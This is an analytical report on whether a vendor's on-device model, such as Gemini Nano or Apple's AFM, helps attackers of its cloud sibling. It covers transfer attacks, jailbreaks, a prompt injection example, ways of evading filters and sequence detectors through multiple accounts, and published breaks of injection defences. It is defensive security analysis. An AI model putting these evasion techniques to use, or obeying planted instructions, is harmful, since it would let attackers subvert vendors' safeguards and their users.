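# How much does a vendor's on-device model help an attacker who can already query its cloud model?

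## What is an on-device sibling, and who can read its weights?

An on-device sibling is a small AI model that a vendor installs on its users' phones, browsers or laptops, and that is related to a larger model on the vendor's servers. The two share at least one of the following: training data, an architecture, weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), or a teacher (a third model whose outputs both learned to imitate). Google puts Gemini Nano into Chrome and onto Android phones, while its larger Gemini models answer queries from data centres. Apple splits the work behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in much the same way. This creates a security problem, because the small model's weights sit on machines that the vendor does not control. Anyone who can read those weights can study a relative of the cloud model for as long as they like,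 and may use what they find to attack the cloud model.

### Why vendors ship two models

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in mobile AI, lists the advantages of local models: they keep the user's data on the phone, answer without a round trip to a server and work without a network. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025), by two Google engineers, adds that a local model costs the developer nothing per call, which matters for tasks like proofreading that people run throughout the day.

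The large model is too big to run on users' devices, so products pair it with a smaller local one. Apple's software chooses between a local and a server model based on how complex a request is and how much personal context it needs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Chrome divides the work by feature. Sims points out in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that the AI Mode in the address bar runs on Google's servers, while the local model handles writing help and a few less prominent features. An ordinary Chrome user with a recent enough computer therefore has a copy of the small model and can query a large one.

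### How a vendor derives the small model

There are four common routes, and vendors combine them.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Three billion weights take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The model keeps its structure and computes almost the same function, with some rounding error. Pruning removes weights, singly or in blocks, that contribute little to the result. Huang and colleagues describe both as routine steps in packaging a model for a phone. They are usually applied last, to a model that was already small, because going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a file only fourfold, which is seldom enough to fit a server model on a phone.

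A vendor can make an on-device sibling by distillation, in which a large model works through many tasks and a small model is trained to imitate its outputs. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the large model supplies answers with a rundown of its reasoning, and the small model trains on both. The article also claims that small models learn Gemini's "internal computations" this way, but the method doesn't guarantee that. Training on outputs trains the small model to produce the same text, and two networks can do that through quite different internal computations. This matters for security because an attacker who holds the small model works from its internals.

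Two models are most loosely related when they are trained separately on shared data. No weights or outputs pass between them, but the shared data may make them fail on the same inputs. Only experiments can show how much each of these relationships helps an attacker.

### What an attacker does with the weights

For example, a company might make a photo app whose local model labels pictures as cats or dogs, and run a larger model on its server that does the same for pictures uploaded to a web album. A prankster might want to upload a picture of his cat that still looks like a cat to people but that the album files under dogs.

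An attacker with only query access can upload pictures and read the labels the cloud model returns. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly alters a picture, uploads it again and checks whether the label has changed, using each result to improve the next attempt.

An attacker who can read the local model's weights has white-box access to that model, so he can compute its gradient. The gradient is a list with one entry for every number in the picture, and each entry gives how much the model's confidence in "cat" would change if that number rose slightly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With white-box access, he can get the whole list in one computation. Rebuilding it through queries, one number at a time, would take about 150,000 altered pictures, though cleverer query attacks need far fewer.

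The prankster adjusts his picture until the local model classifies it as a dog, then uploads it to the album. This is called a transfer attack, and the local model is the surrogate, a stand-in to which he has full access. The attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, which he can't be sure of until he tries. The gradient is a rougher guide for text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

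Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, this attacker falls into two categories at once. He is a "model-level" adversary towards his own phone, where he reads the model file, and an "input-level" adversary towards the server, where he controls only what he sends. Their survey leaves out attacks on cloud models unless on-device inference is directly involved, so it mainly covers his first step, reading the model on the phone.

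Attackers want different things, and the evidence on one aim does not carry over neatly to another.

Evading a classifier means making it give a wrong label, as in the cat picture, so success is easy to measure. Spam filters are a common target. Apple's devices include one that sorts text messages into promotional and transactional, and *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily small edits to a message change the label.

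A jailbreak gets a language model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. The attacker here is the user, who sees every answer. Scoring the answers is harder than seeing them, because a model may stop refusing and still give a worthless answer.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in a document that someone else's AI assistant will read. For example, a hotel might add a line to its web page telling any assistant to recommend that hotel first. The attacker never sees the victim's session, so he cannot adjust the text based on how it went. But he can test the text beforehand, either on a surrogate model or on the same cloud model through his own account, which requires no access to weights.

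### Gemini Nano and cloud Gemini

Google (2026) reports that Gemini Nano was available on more than 140 million Android devices by April 2026, and Chen and Iyengar call Chrome its widest deployment. Chrome first tests the speed of the computer's graphics processor. It then downloads either a larger variant of the model, such as one with 4 billion parameters (weights), or a smaller one with 2 billion, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Machines that fail every test get no model. Each update is a complete new model, so anyone who keeps the old files accumulates one full set of weights per version.

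Google is open about where the model on the newest phones comes from. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (April 2026) described Gemma 4, a family of open models, as the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, then forthcoming, and said Nano 4 would add further performance optimization. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that by late August Google listed seven phones that support Nano 4, four from its Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables.

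Gemma's weights are public by design. Shrivastava, in *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC*, notes that anyone may download them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. He also relays Google's statement that Gemma 4 has the same "research foundation" as Gemini 3, a generation of its proprietary models. That phrase could mean that the models share training data or that Gemini served as Gemma's teacher, or it could mean little more than that the same engineers used the same methods. Chou and Chang do not explain the link between Gemma and cloud Gemini, which is what matters to an attacker.

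An outsider who wants a relative of Gemini does not need to extract one from a Pixel 11, because Google releases the base model, Gemma 4. If Gemma 4 resembles Gemini closely enough to be useful in an attack, encrypting the copy on the phone would protect very little. This may not hold for Chrome, because Google's description of the browser's model dates from October 2025, before Gemma 4 came out.

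### Apple's models, and Google's part in them

Apple described its current models, the third generation, in June 2026. Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, stored in flash, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time, through a technique that Apple's researchers developed from pruning. Three more models run on servers: a general model called AFM 3 Cloud, an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro for the hardest requests.

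Apple says more than Google about how its models are related. It writes that all of them "shared a common initial foundation" before they were specialized for their architectures and uses. This might mean that the models began from the same weights, or only that they went through a common early stage of training. The small model, AFM 3 Core, is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every answer, while the server model, AFM 3 Cloud, is a mixture of experts, which uses different groups of weights for different inputs. The small model is therefore not a cut-down copy of the server model. Apple also used quantization-aware training, which simulates the later loss of precision during training so that the model learns to tolerate it.

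Google's role in Apple's models has to be inferred from several sources. In January, Apple and Google said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In March, MacRumors relayed The Information's report that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and could distil smaller models from it. In June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. At the same session, according to MacRumors, his colleague Amar Subramanya said the four models built for Apple's own chips were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

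These statements are consistent if Gemini was a teacher, meaning that Apple trained its models on Gemini's outputs but shipped no part of Gemini. MacRumors interprets the session this way. Less is known about AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Subramanya compared its quality to that of Gemini's frontier models, but the report doesn't include any explanation from him of how Apple trained it.

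Apple's on-device models probably have relatives at two companies. Their tie to Apple's own server model should be the closer one, since they share a foundation with it as well as a teacher. As far as public statements show, they are connected to Gemini only through Gemini's outputs. Even that connection is awkward for Google, because a vendor that lets another company distil its model no longer decides alone who ships a sibling of it or how well that sibling is protected.

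Outsiders can also query both Apple models. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports benchmark tests that outside researchers ran on the previous generation of Apple's server model. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, found that any script on a Mac with macOS 27 can call the larger on-device model. This query access does not provide gradients.

### How readable are the weights?

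Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano is an ordinary file. After complaints in spring 2026 that the browser had installed it without asking, a reporter for Engadget found it on his own Mac, at a little over 4 gigabytes (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Google has since confirmed the approximate size (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). White-box access also requires knowing how the numbers in the file fit together, and Engadget did not examine the format. But Chen and Iyengar describe the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome as fully open source, so the design is not much of a secret. It seems prudent for a vendor in this position to assume that a determined person can read the model.

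The best evidence for Apple concerns a different kind of model. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 files and bundles in Core ML, Apple's format for on-device models, from system software that Apple distributes publicly and from their own devices. In 368 of them, or 32 per cent, they found learned parameters in plaintext, with no encryption that their analysis recognized. Those 368 include copies of the same model from different platforms, so the number of distinct models is smaller. Of the 281 blocks of raw numbers behind the result, 43 passed the test only on samples that did not vary, and a stricter test leaves 238 blocks and cuts the volume from about 370 to 177 mebibytes. Neither caveat changes the main finding that Apple leaves many of its small task models readable. Quantization does not hide the weights either, since a weight stored in 8 bits is as readable as one stored in 32.

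The same study includes a case of incomplete white-box access. The researchers recovered the network behind the American version of the message filter, but not the component that turns text into the network's input. They had to invent a substitute, and they treat their results on that filter as an approximate upper bound.

None of this covers Apple's language model. The weight files in the inventory total about 763 mebibytes, and a language model of 3 billion parameters would take up some 715 of those even at 2 bits per weight, so it can hardly be among them. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from RSAC, the organization behind the RSA security conference, reports that, as far as its researchers could determine, users and apps cannot access the model's plaintext weights and must go through Apple's programming interface. This is an informed judgement, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration.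 It is also dated, because RSAC took its findings to Apple in October 2025, before the third generation existed. Simon, writing a year later, opened no model files because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, but the licence would not stop an attacker.

Apple's adapter-training kit for developers may invalidate RSAC's judgement. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a fixed base model, and the usual way of training one computes gradients through the base. A kit that does this on the developer's own computer has to include the base weights in usable form, however well the copy on the phone is protected. RSAC's article does not discuss the kit. It is safer to read RSAC's sentence as describing what users and apps can reach on a device, and to treat the secrecy of Apple's language model as unproven.

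In the worst case for the vendor, the attacker has every weight of the on-device sibling. Even without them, he could try attacks directly on the cloud model and learn from its replies, prepare them on another company's open model, or start from published jailbreaks. The sibling's marginal attack value is how much it helps him beyond the best combination of those methods.

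## How should the added value be defined and measured?

Measuring the on-device model's added value means comparing an attacker who has its weights with an otherwise identical attacker who doesn't. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) make this comparison for image classifiers in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Their study is a good starting point, although their attacker without the on-device model is worse equipped than a real one would be.

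### Two security games

Hong and colleagues describe the comparison as two games between a vendor and an attacker.

In Game A, the vendor trains a large cloud model and lets the attacker query it. The attacker draws an ordinary input at random, such as a photo, and makes small changes to it, guided by the cloud model's answers. He wins if the cloud model misclassifies the altered photo. His effort is measured by the number of queries he makes.

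In Game B, the vendor trains the cloud model in the same way, but also builds a small model for users' devices and gives the attacker its weights. The attacker still has to fool the cloud model. Only his queries to the cloud model count, so he can run the small model as often as he likes.

Hong and colleagues call the difference between his chances the vulnerability increase:

Pr[attacker succeeds in Game B] − Pr[attacker succeeds in Game A]

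Confusingly, they introduce this formula as a difference in the number of queries, but then explain that it uses success rates and that they compare query counts when the success rates are similar. In their experiments, an attacker who has not fooled the cloud model after 4,000 queries on a picture counts as having failed.

In these games, the vendor only has to avoid making the cloud model easier to attack when it ships the small model. It doesn't have to build a cloud model that resists attack, which Hong and colleagues say nobody can yet do without losing accuracy, multiplying the computation or giving up on the largest models.

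### What the attacker in Game A lacks

Even without the on-device model, a real attacker can use other companies' open models and published attacks as well as query the cloud model. If these already provide most of the same gains, a comparison with cloud queries alone overstates the on-device model's added value.

Hong and colleagues partly recognize this. They note that a vendor could train its on-device model on different data, with a different architecture and training setup, and that the attacker's advantage would then be zero because he could have built such a model himself. But this holds only if the attacker in Game A may train his own surrogate. If he is limited to queries, even an unrelated on-device model can help him somewhat.

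The added value depends heavily on the baseline. In one test, attacks fooled the cloud model 28 per cent of the time with no surrogate, 82 per cent with a surrogate trained from scratch and 100 per cent with a quantized sibling. The sibling therefore added 72 percentage points compared with no surrogate, or 18 compared with the surrogate trained from scratch. The 18-point figure may understate the benefit to some attackers, because the surrogate trained from scratch had the cloud model's architecture, which an outsider might not know.

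### A stricter definition

A fairer baseline gives the attacker everything he would have if the vendor had never shipped the small model. Let b be his budget, and let S(b, tools) be the success rate of the best attack he can mount with a given set of tools without exceeding that budget. The sibling's marginal attack value is then:

V(b) = S(b, alternatives + sibling) − S(b, alternatives)

This formulation adapts Hong and colleagues' definition. The best attack may combine several alternatives, for instance by preparing a picture on an open model and finishing it with a few queries.

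The same idea can be put in terms of cost. Let C(s, tools) be the least the attacker must spend to reach a success rate s:

Saving(s) = C(s, alternatives) − C(s, alternatives + sibling)

The saving can be measured in queries, money, time or exposure, meaning the number of suspicious requests that the vendor could notice before the attack works. Reducing one of these can increase another. Extracting a well-protected model from a phone might save an attacker thousands of queries but take him weeks. Hong and colleagues' games count only queries, so they leave out those weeks. If he can't reach the success rate without the sibling, whatever resources he uses, the saving has no finite value and only V(b) is usable.

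Both measures subtract instead of dividing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why this is sensible for risks in general, noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an on-device model that doubles an attacker's success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent does less damage than one that raises it from 40 to 60 per cent.

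### What follows from the definition

The added value cannot be negative, because an attacker can ignore the on-device model, though an experiment can still measure it as negative. When Hong and colleagues tested Google's AutoML service, a query attack guided by the on-device model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent with no surrogate. Such a result points to a poor attack or to chance. It doesn't mean that releasing the on-device model protected the cloud model.

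The value also cannot exceed 1 − S(b, alternatives). If the alternatives already succeed 95 per cent of the time, the sibling can add at most 5 points, and the vendor can learn this without testing the sibling. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that releasing the small model does no further harm when the cloud model is trivial to fool. A low limit means that the cloud model is already vulnerable. If the vendor repairs it so that published attacks stop working, the sibling could add more, and the vendor should measure again.

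An on-device model can save an attacker many queries even when it barely changes the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker with the model needs 20 queries to succeed and one without it needs 2,000. With a budget of 5,000 queries, both succeed. If the vendor suspends accounts after a few hundred suspicious requests, only the attacker with the model succeeds. On a plot of success against query budget, with one curve for each attacker, V(b) is the vertical gap between the curves and the number of queries saved is the horizontal gap.

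### An invented example

In this example, an attacker wants a photo album to file his cat under dogs. His budget is the number of test uploads he can make per picture. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Budget (uploads) | Queries only (Game A) | Queries and sibling (Game B) | All alternatives | All alternatives and sibling | Game B minus Game A | Marginal attack value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
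| 1,000 | 40% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 54 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 70% | 85% | 75 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 25% | 70% | 64 points | 45 points |

With 1,000 uploads, the sibling raises the attacker's success rate from 40 per cent with queries alone to 94 per cent. But he could have reached 93 per cent without it by using open models and published attacks. Adding the sibling to those gives him 2 more points, so a vendor that spent a lot of money hiding it would gain almost nothing.

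With 10 uploads, the sibling raises the attacker's success rate by 45 percentage points. He now has too few uploads to correct the open models' errors, so it matters much more how closely his surrogate resembles the target. The table also shows that he needs 100 uploads to succeed 70 per cent of the time without the sibling, but only 10 with it.

The sibling undoes much of the protection a vendor gets from limiting queries. Cutting the prankster from 1,000 uploads to 10 lowers his success rate from 93 to 25 per cent without the sibling, but only from 95 to 70 per cent with it. These rates depend on his total uploads across all accounts, so he could get back to 1,000 by opening a hundred accounts with 10 uploads each.

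The budget should depend on the attack. In prompt injection, the attacker may rehearse any number of times but get only one attempt per victim, so rehearsals and attempts need separate limits.

### How to measure it

S(b, tools) refers to the best possible attack, but an experiment only finds the best attack that somebody tried. Experiments are therefore likely to underestimate both terms of V(b), and their difference can come out too high or too low. Researchers who put much more effort into attacking the sibling than the open models will overstate the sibling's value, so they need to put similar effort into both.

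The added value could be measured by adapting the human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such studies for estimating the risk from new models. For an on-device model and its cloud sibling, one could give two equally skilled teams the same budget and the same alternatives, and give only one team the on-device model's weights.

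Small effects take many trials to detect. Suppose each team makes 100 independent attempts, and the teams succeed 93 and 95 times, as in the first row of the table. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to +9 points, so the sibling could add nothing or close the whole remaining gap. With 1,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between about 0 and 4 points. Raman and colleagues note that a developer can compare either the average estimate or the upper end of the interval with a risk threshold. A vendor that wants to claim its sibling adds almost nothing should use the upper end.

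### The debate over marginal risk

Researchers and officials have debated the same kind of comparison for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used "marginal risk" to mean the risk of deliberate misuse that such models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that information is already on the internet, so the marginal risk is smaller than this ability alone would suggest. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that an earlier policy brief by some of the same people had recommended this approach.

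Kapoor and colleagues ask an analyst to describe the threat, then the risk and defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They tentatively judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. An on-device model's added value to an attacker may vary just as much between fooling a classifier and jailbreaking a language model.

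The approach reached US policy through *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights. But the agency admitted that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

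NTIA counted models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as part of the baseline, which would include Chrome's 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemini Nano. This cutoff makes sense for assessing what a model can do by itself, since small models can do less, but it doesn't help assess what a small model reveals about its larger sibling.

Comparing a model with what is already available is now common in safety policy, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats this as the appropriate standard for safety assessments. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

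### Can a rising baseline excuse anything?

The main objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, and a particularly bad one for open weights, which nobody can recall after release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, attacks the concept as a way of justifying unacceptable risks.

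The problem can also arise between two small models from the same vendor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either model alone raises an attacker's success rate from 30 to 80 per cent, and that having both is no better than having one. Each model then adds nothing for an attacker who already has the other, even though the two together add 50 percentage points.

Google may be in this position with Gemma 4 and its offshoot Gemini Nano 4, since an attacker who already has Gemma may gain very little from Nano. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the general question of whether a company's own systems belong in its baseline. Sibling models should not be included, so the alternatives cover only *other* vendors' open models. Google would have to assess Gemma and Nano together.

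The baseline can still rise when other companies release models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar arguments that relaxing their own safeguards would add little to the total risk if a competitor had an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly if it relaxed its safeguards for this reason and to stay more protective than the competitor.

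Williams and colleagues doubt that the total would stay the same. For misuse, it would do so only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. V(b) accounts for the last condition, because it compares the best combinations of tools, but not for the other two. It assumes the attacker knows which open model makes the best surrogate. A less informed attacker may start with the vendor's own small model because it is obviously related to the cloud model, so the small model could be worth more to him than V(b) suggests.

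The best reply to the objection is that marginal value addresses a narrower question than the critics have in mind, namely whether withholding or changing one small model would make a difference. If open models already give attackers a 93 per cent success rate, withholding the sibling would achieve little, however those models came to be available. Such a rate is probably intolerable, but that is a separate question. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework cannot settle release decisions alone, partly because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. A vendor should therefore publish S(b, alternatives) next to V(b), with the date and the list of alternatives it tested. In the invented example, reporting only the 2 points would leave out the more worrying number, the 93 per cent success rate.

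## How far does an attacker get without the sibling?

In recent tests, attackers without a sibling usually succeeded, so a sibling could not have helped them much. But their success rates drop sharply when they need a precise result, have to keep their changes small, or get no feedback from the target. In those cases, a sibling could still make a large difference.

### Direct queries

The broadest evidence on direct attacks against language models comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The designers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automatic attacks not tuned to the defence. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although most of the designers had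 reported attack success rates near zero.

An attacker's options depend on his access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access from two kinds of query access. In the first kind, the attacker receives numerical scores with each answer, such as the probability of every possible next word. In the second, he sees only the finished text or label, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

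The paper groups its main results by type of attack, but each type needs a certain level of access. Gradient attacks need the weights. Two automatic attacks work without gradients. The reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write attack texts, using the scores of its earlier attempts. The search attack has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. More than 500 human testers also attacked by trial and error in an online contest, sometimes with little information about the target.

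RPO is a defence that adds an automatically optimized protective text to the model's instructions. The gradient attack got past it 96 per cent of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98 per cent. The target's own gradients gave no advantage here, so gradients from a related model would probably not have helped either. But this is only one comparison, and both rates are too close to 100 per cent to show much difference. Gradients might matter more against a defence that the other attacks could not break.

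Defences against prompt injection did no better. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of a model's input so that the model can tell them from planted instructions. Fixed attacks on it succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95 per cent. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, fixed attacks succeeded in 2 per cent of cases and the search attack in 96 per cent.

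The human testers did best of all. On a selection of scenarios where both were tried, the search attack succeeded in 69 per cent and the humans in every one. But the human figure pools results from the whole contest, so a lone attacker should expect a lower success rate.

These success rates also assume a very generous computing budget. Nasr and colleagues chose it to find out whether anyone could break a defence at all, not how much effort it would take. An attacker who pays for his own queries and risks losing his account may succeed less often.

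### What queries cost, and how vendors notice them

Some attacks cost little in query fees. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered pictures so that commercial models would misdescribe them. One version of the attack used 121 queries to the target per picture, which cost about 15 cents on GPT-5 and 21 cents on Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the GPT-5 rate, the 4,000 queries per picture that Hong and colleagues allowed their attackers would cost about $5.

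Blind trial-and-error attacks can need far more queries. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a query attack on a commercial model that helps programmers find code. Disguising 1,000 pieces of code took about 10.8 million calls, or 10,800 per piece. At one call per second, that would take 125 days.

GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, also shows how many tries an attack can take. By Nasr and colleagues' count, it tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). An attacker who holds the model needs only computing time to run these tests. Sending them to a vendor at one request per second would take three days and, at the GPT-5 rate above, cost about $325. GCG needs gradients, so nobody could run it unmodified on a cloud model, but the same estimates apply to any attack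 that needs this many tries.

Rate limits lengthen these times, but the attacker can shorten them by opening more accounts. Logs are a greater danger to him because a vendor can search them weeks later, find the accounts that share a payment card or an address, and ban them all together.

Vendors can look for attacks by checking each request on its own (a content filter) or by comparing it with earlier requests from the same user (a sequence detector). In a query attack on a picture, the attacker sends hundreds of near-identical copies of it. Ordinary users seldom do this, so a sequence detector can raise an alarm even though no single copy looks suspicious.

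An attacker can get around a sequence detector by spreading his queries over many accounts, varying them more than the attack requires, or sending fewer. Text is harder to monitor than pictures, because honest users also rephrase a question several times when the first answer disappoints them. An attacker can also send only harmless questions and train an imitation of the cloud model on the answers.

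The attack studies are a poor guide to how often vendors catch such people. Nasr and colleagues told the providers they used what their contest was for, so the testers probably had little reason to fear a ban. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy evidently got 12,100 queries through to each of their targets, 121 for each of 100 pictures, and most were near-copies of other queries. This shows that a commercial service may tolerate such traffic from researchers, but not that it would from everyone. A vendor that relies on a sequence detector should test it the way Nasr's team tested other defences, with an attacker who knows how it works and has several accounts.

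Monitoring is most effective against an attacker who can only query the cloud model. It is much less effective against someone who prepares an attack on a surrogate model and sends it once, because there is no sequence of requests to analyze. Tighter query limits therefore make every surrogate more attractive to attackers, including other companies' open models.

### Filters that show only a verdict

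Some cloud models have no open interface. For example, an abuse filter behind a mail service or an upload form may show users only whether their message went through.

Most published attacks on filters assume more than that. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that screen a model's input for planted instructions, and their search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them, including Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google that they placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against the fourth, PIGuard, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

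Without the score, an attacker learns only whether each attempt passed. That slows an automatic search, but attackers can still succeed because people are good at guessing what a filter looks for. The human testers produced 123 successful injections against the filters even in the contest's strictest setting. Nasr's team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Keeping a defence's design secret can help the defender, but it was far from enough for a defence called MELON. MELON runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless task the second time. If the model takes the same actions both times, a planted instruction probably caused them. The search attack beat MELON 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, and 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it.

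More evidence on hidden checks comes from Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They studied systems that answer questions about pictures and pass on an answer only if the model seems confident in it. An attacker with white-box access could change the picture slightly so that the answer stayed the same but the confidence reversed. One such check then accepted up to 84.8 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously caught. Moving the check to a separately trained model helped against transfer attacks, but the protection weakened once the attacker could query that model and collapsed when he had its gradients.

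The comparison is loose because a confidence check is not an abuse filter, but it suggests that much of a hidden filter's strength comes from the attacker's lack of access. If the vendor also installs a small, related filter on users' phones, an attacker can compute gradients on that filter, which may resemble the hidden one more closely than any open model does.

The hardest target is a system that does not show its verdicts, such as one that accepts every upload and quietly marks some accounts for review. The attacker cannot tell whether an attempt worked, so he cannot improve it step by step or find out which published attacks still succeed. He has to test his attacks on another model, and his choice of model matters more than it would against a chatbot that answers every question.

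### Other vendors' open models

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show what an attacker can do with open models when the target accepts pictures. Their attack makes the target describe one picture as if it were another, which is different from a jailbreak. GPT-5, for example, describes a panda as a dog.

They computed gradients on eight open image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers a model can use. To decide which parts of the picture to change most, they asked an open model, Qwen3-VL, about copies with patches hidden. In the version that uses 121 target queries, they asked the target these questions instead, but still computed gradients on the open encoders. They tried 100 pairs of pictures on each target.

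| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target queries | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| 121 target queries per picture | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 121 queries, closer match required | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 121 queries, half the permitted pixel change | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 121 queries, a quarter of the permitted pixel change | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The attacks in the first two rows already succeed so often that a sibling could add little. For an attacker with 121 target queries, it could add at most 3 percentage points on GPT-5, 15 on Gemini and 30 on Claude. Without target queries, those limits rise to 7, 19 and 36 points. The limits of 7 and 19 are too high, because older attacks that also used only open surrogates reached 96 per cent on GPT-5 and 84 per cent on Gemini in the same test, which leaves 4 and 16 points.

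These numbers are approximate because each target had only 100 pairs. For Claude, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 64 per cent figure runs from 54 to 73. The intervals with and without target queries overlap for all three models, so the apparent gain of 4 to 6 points from querying the target could partly be chance.

The lower rows matter more for a vendor, because an attacker may need the model to report particular details. In the first two rows, an attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered picture scored at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to its description of the attacker's target picture. That threshold is reasonable for conveying the general subject, and human judges who checked the results of the version without target queries arrived at nearly the same success rates (92, 79 and 62 per cent). When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy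 raised the threshold to 0.7, the success rates fell by more than half, and on Claude to 11 per cent.

Limiting the attack to smaller changes to the picture had a similar effect. The main test allowed every colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, to move by up to 16. With a limit of 8, the attack still worked on GPT-5 but mostly failed on Claude. Under that limit, a sibling could in principle add up to 54 points on Gemini and 95 on Claude. This test doesn't show how much a sibling would actually add, since such small changes may be too weak to redirect these models, whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

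Processing the picture before it reaches the model also helped the defender a little. On 50 pictures, averaging neighbouring pixels cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 94 to 56 per cent. Ordinary JPEG compression made almost no difference.

Direct queries worked much less well than good surrogates in this setting. An earlier attack, which started from an open model and refined each picture with about 800 queries to the target, succeeded on 3 per cent of pictures with GPT-5, 2 per cent with Gemini and none with Claude. A stronger query attack might do better, but nearly all the success in this test came from gradients computed on open models.

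The result for Claude also shows how quickly an estimate of what a sibling could add can become outdated. The best older attack reached 20 per cent, so a vendor relying on it would have concluded that a sibling could add up to 80 points. The new method reached 64 per cent without using anything from the vendor, which lowers that maximum to 36 points.

Open models save an attacker even more effort in code search. A code search engine takes a description such as "fastest way to load data" and returns the code that its model scores as most similar. The attacker wants the engine to return his own code, which may be malicious, so he renames its variables and functions, without changing what the code does, until the model rates it a good match.

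Wang and colleagues prepared such code on CodeT5+, a small open model, and then tested it on Voyage-code-3, a commercial one. This took 1,000 calls, one per piece of code, and raised the similarity score for every piece. The query attack used 10.8 million calls and raised the score for 907 pieces, and its average increase was less than a fifth as large.

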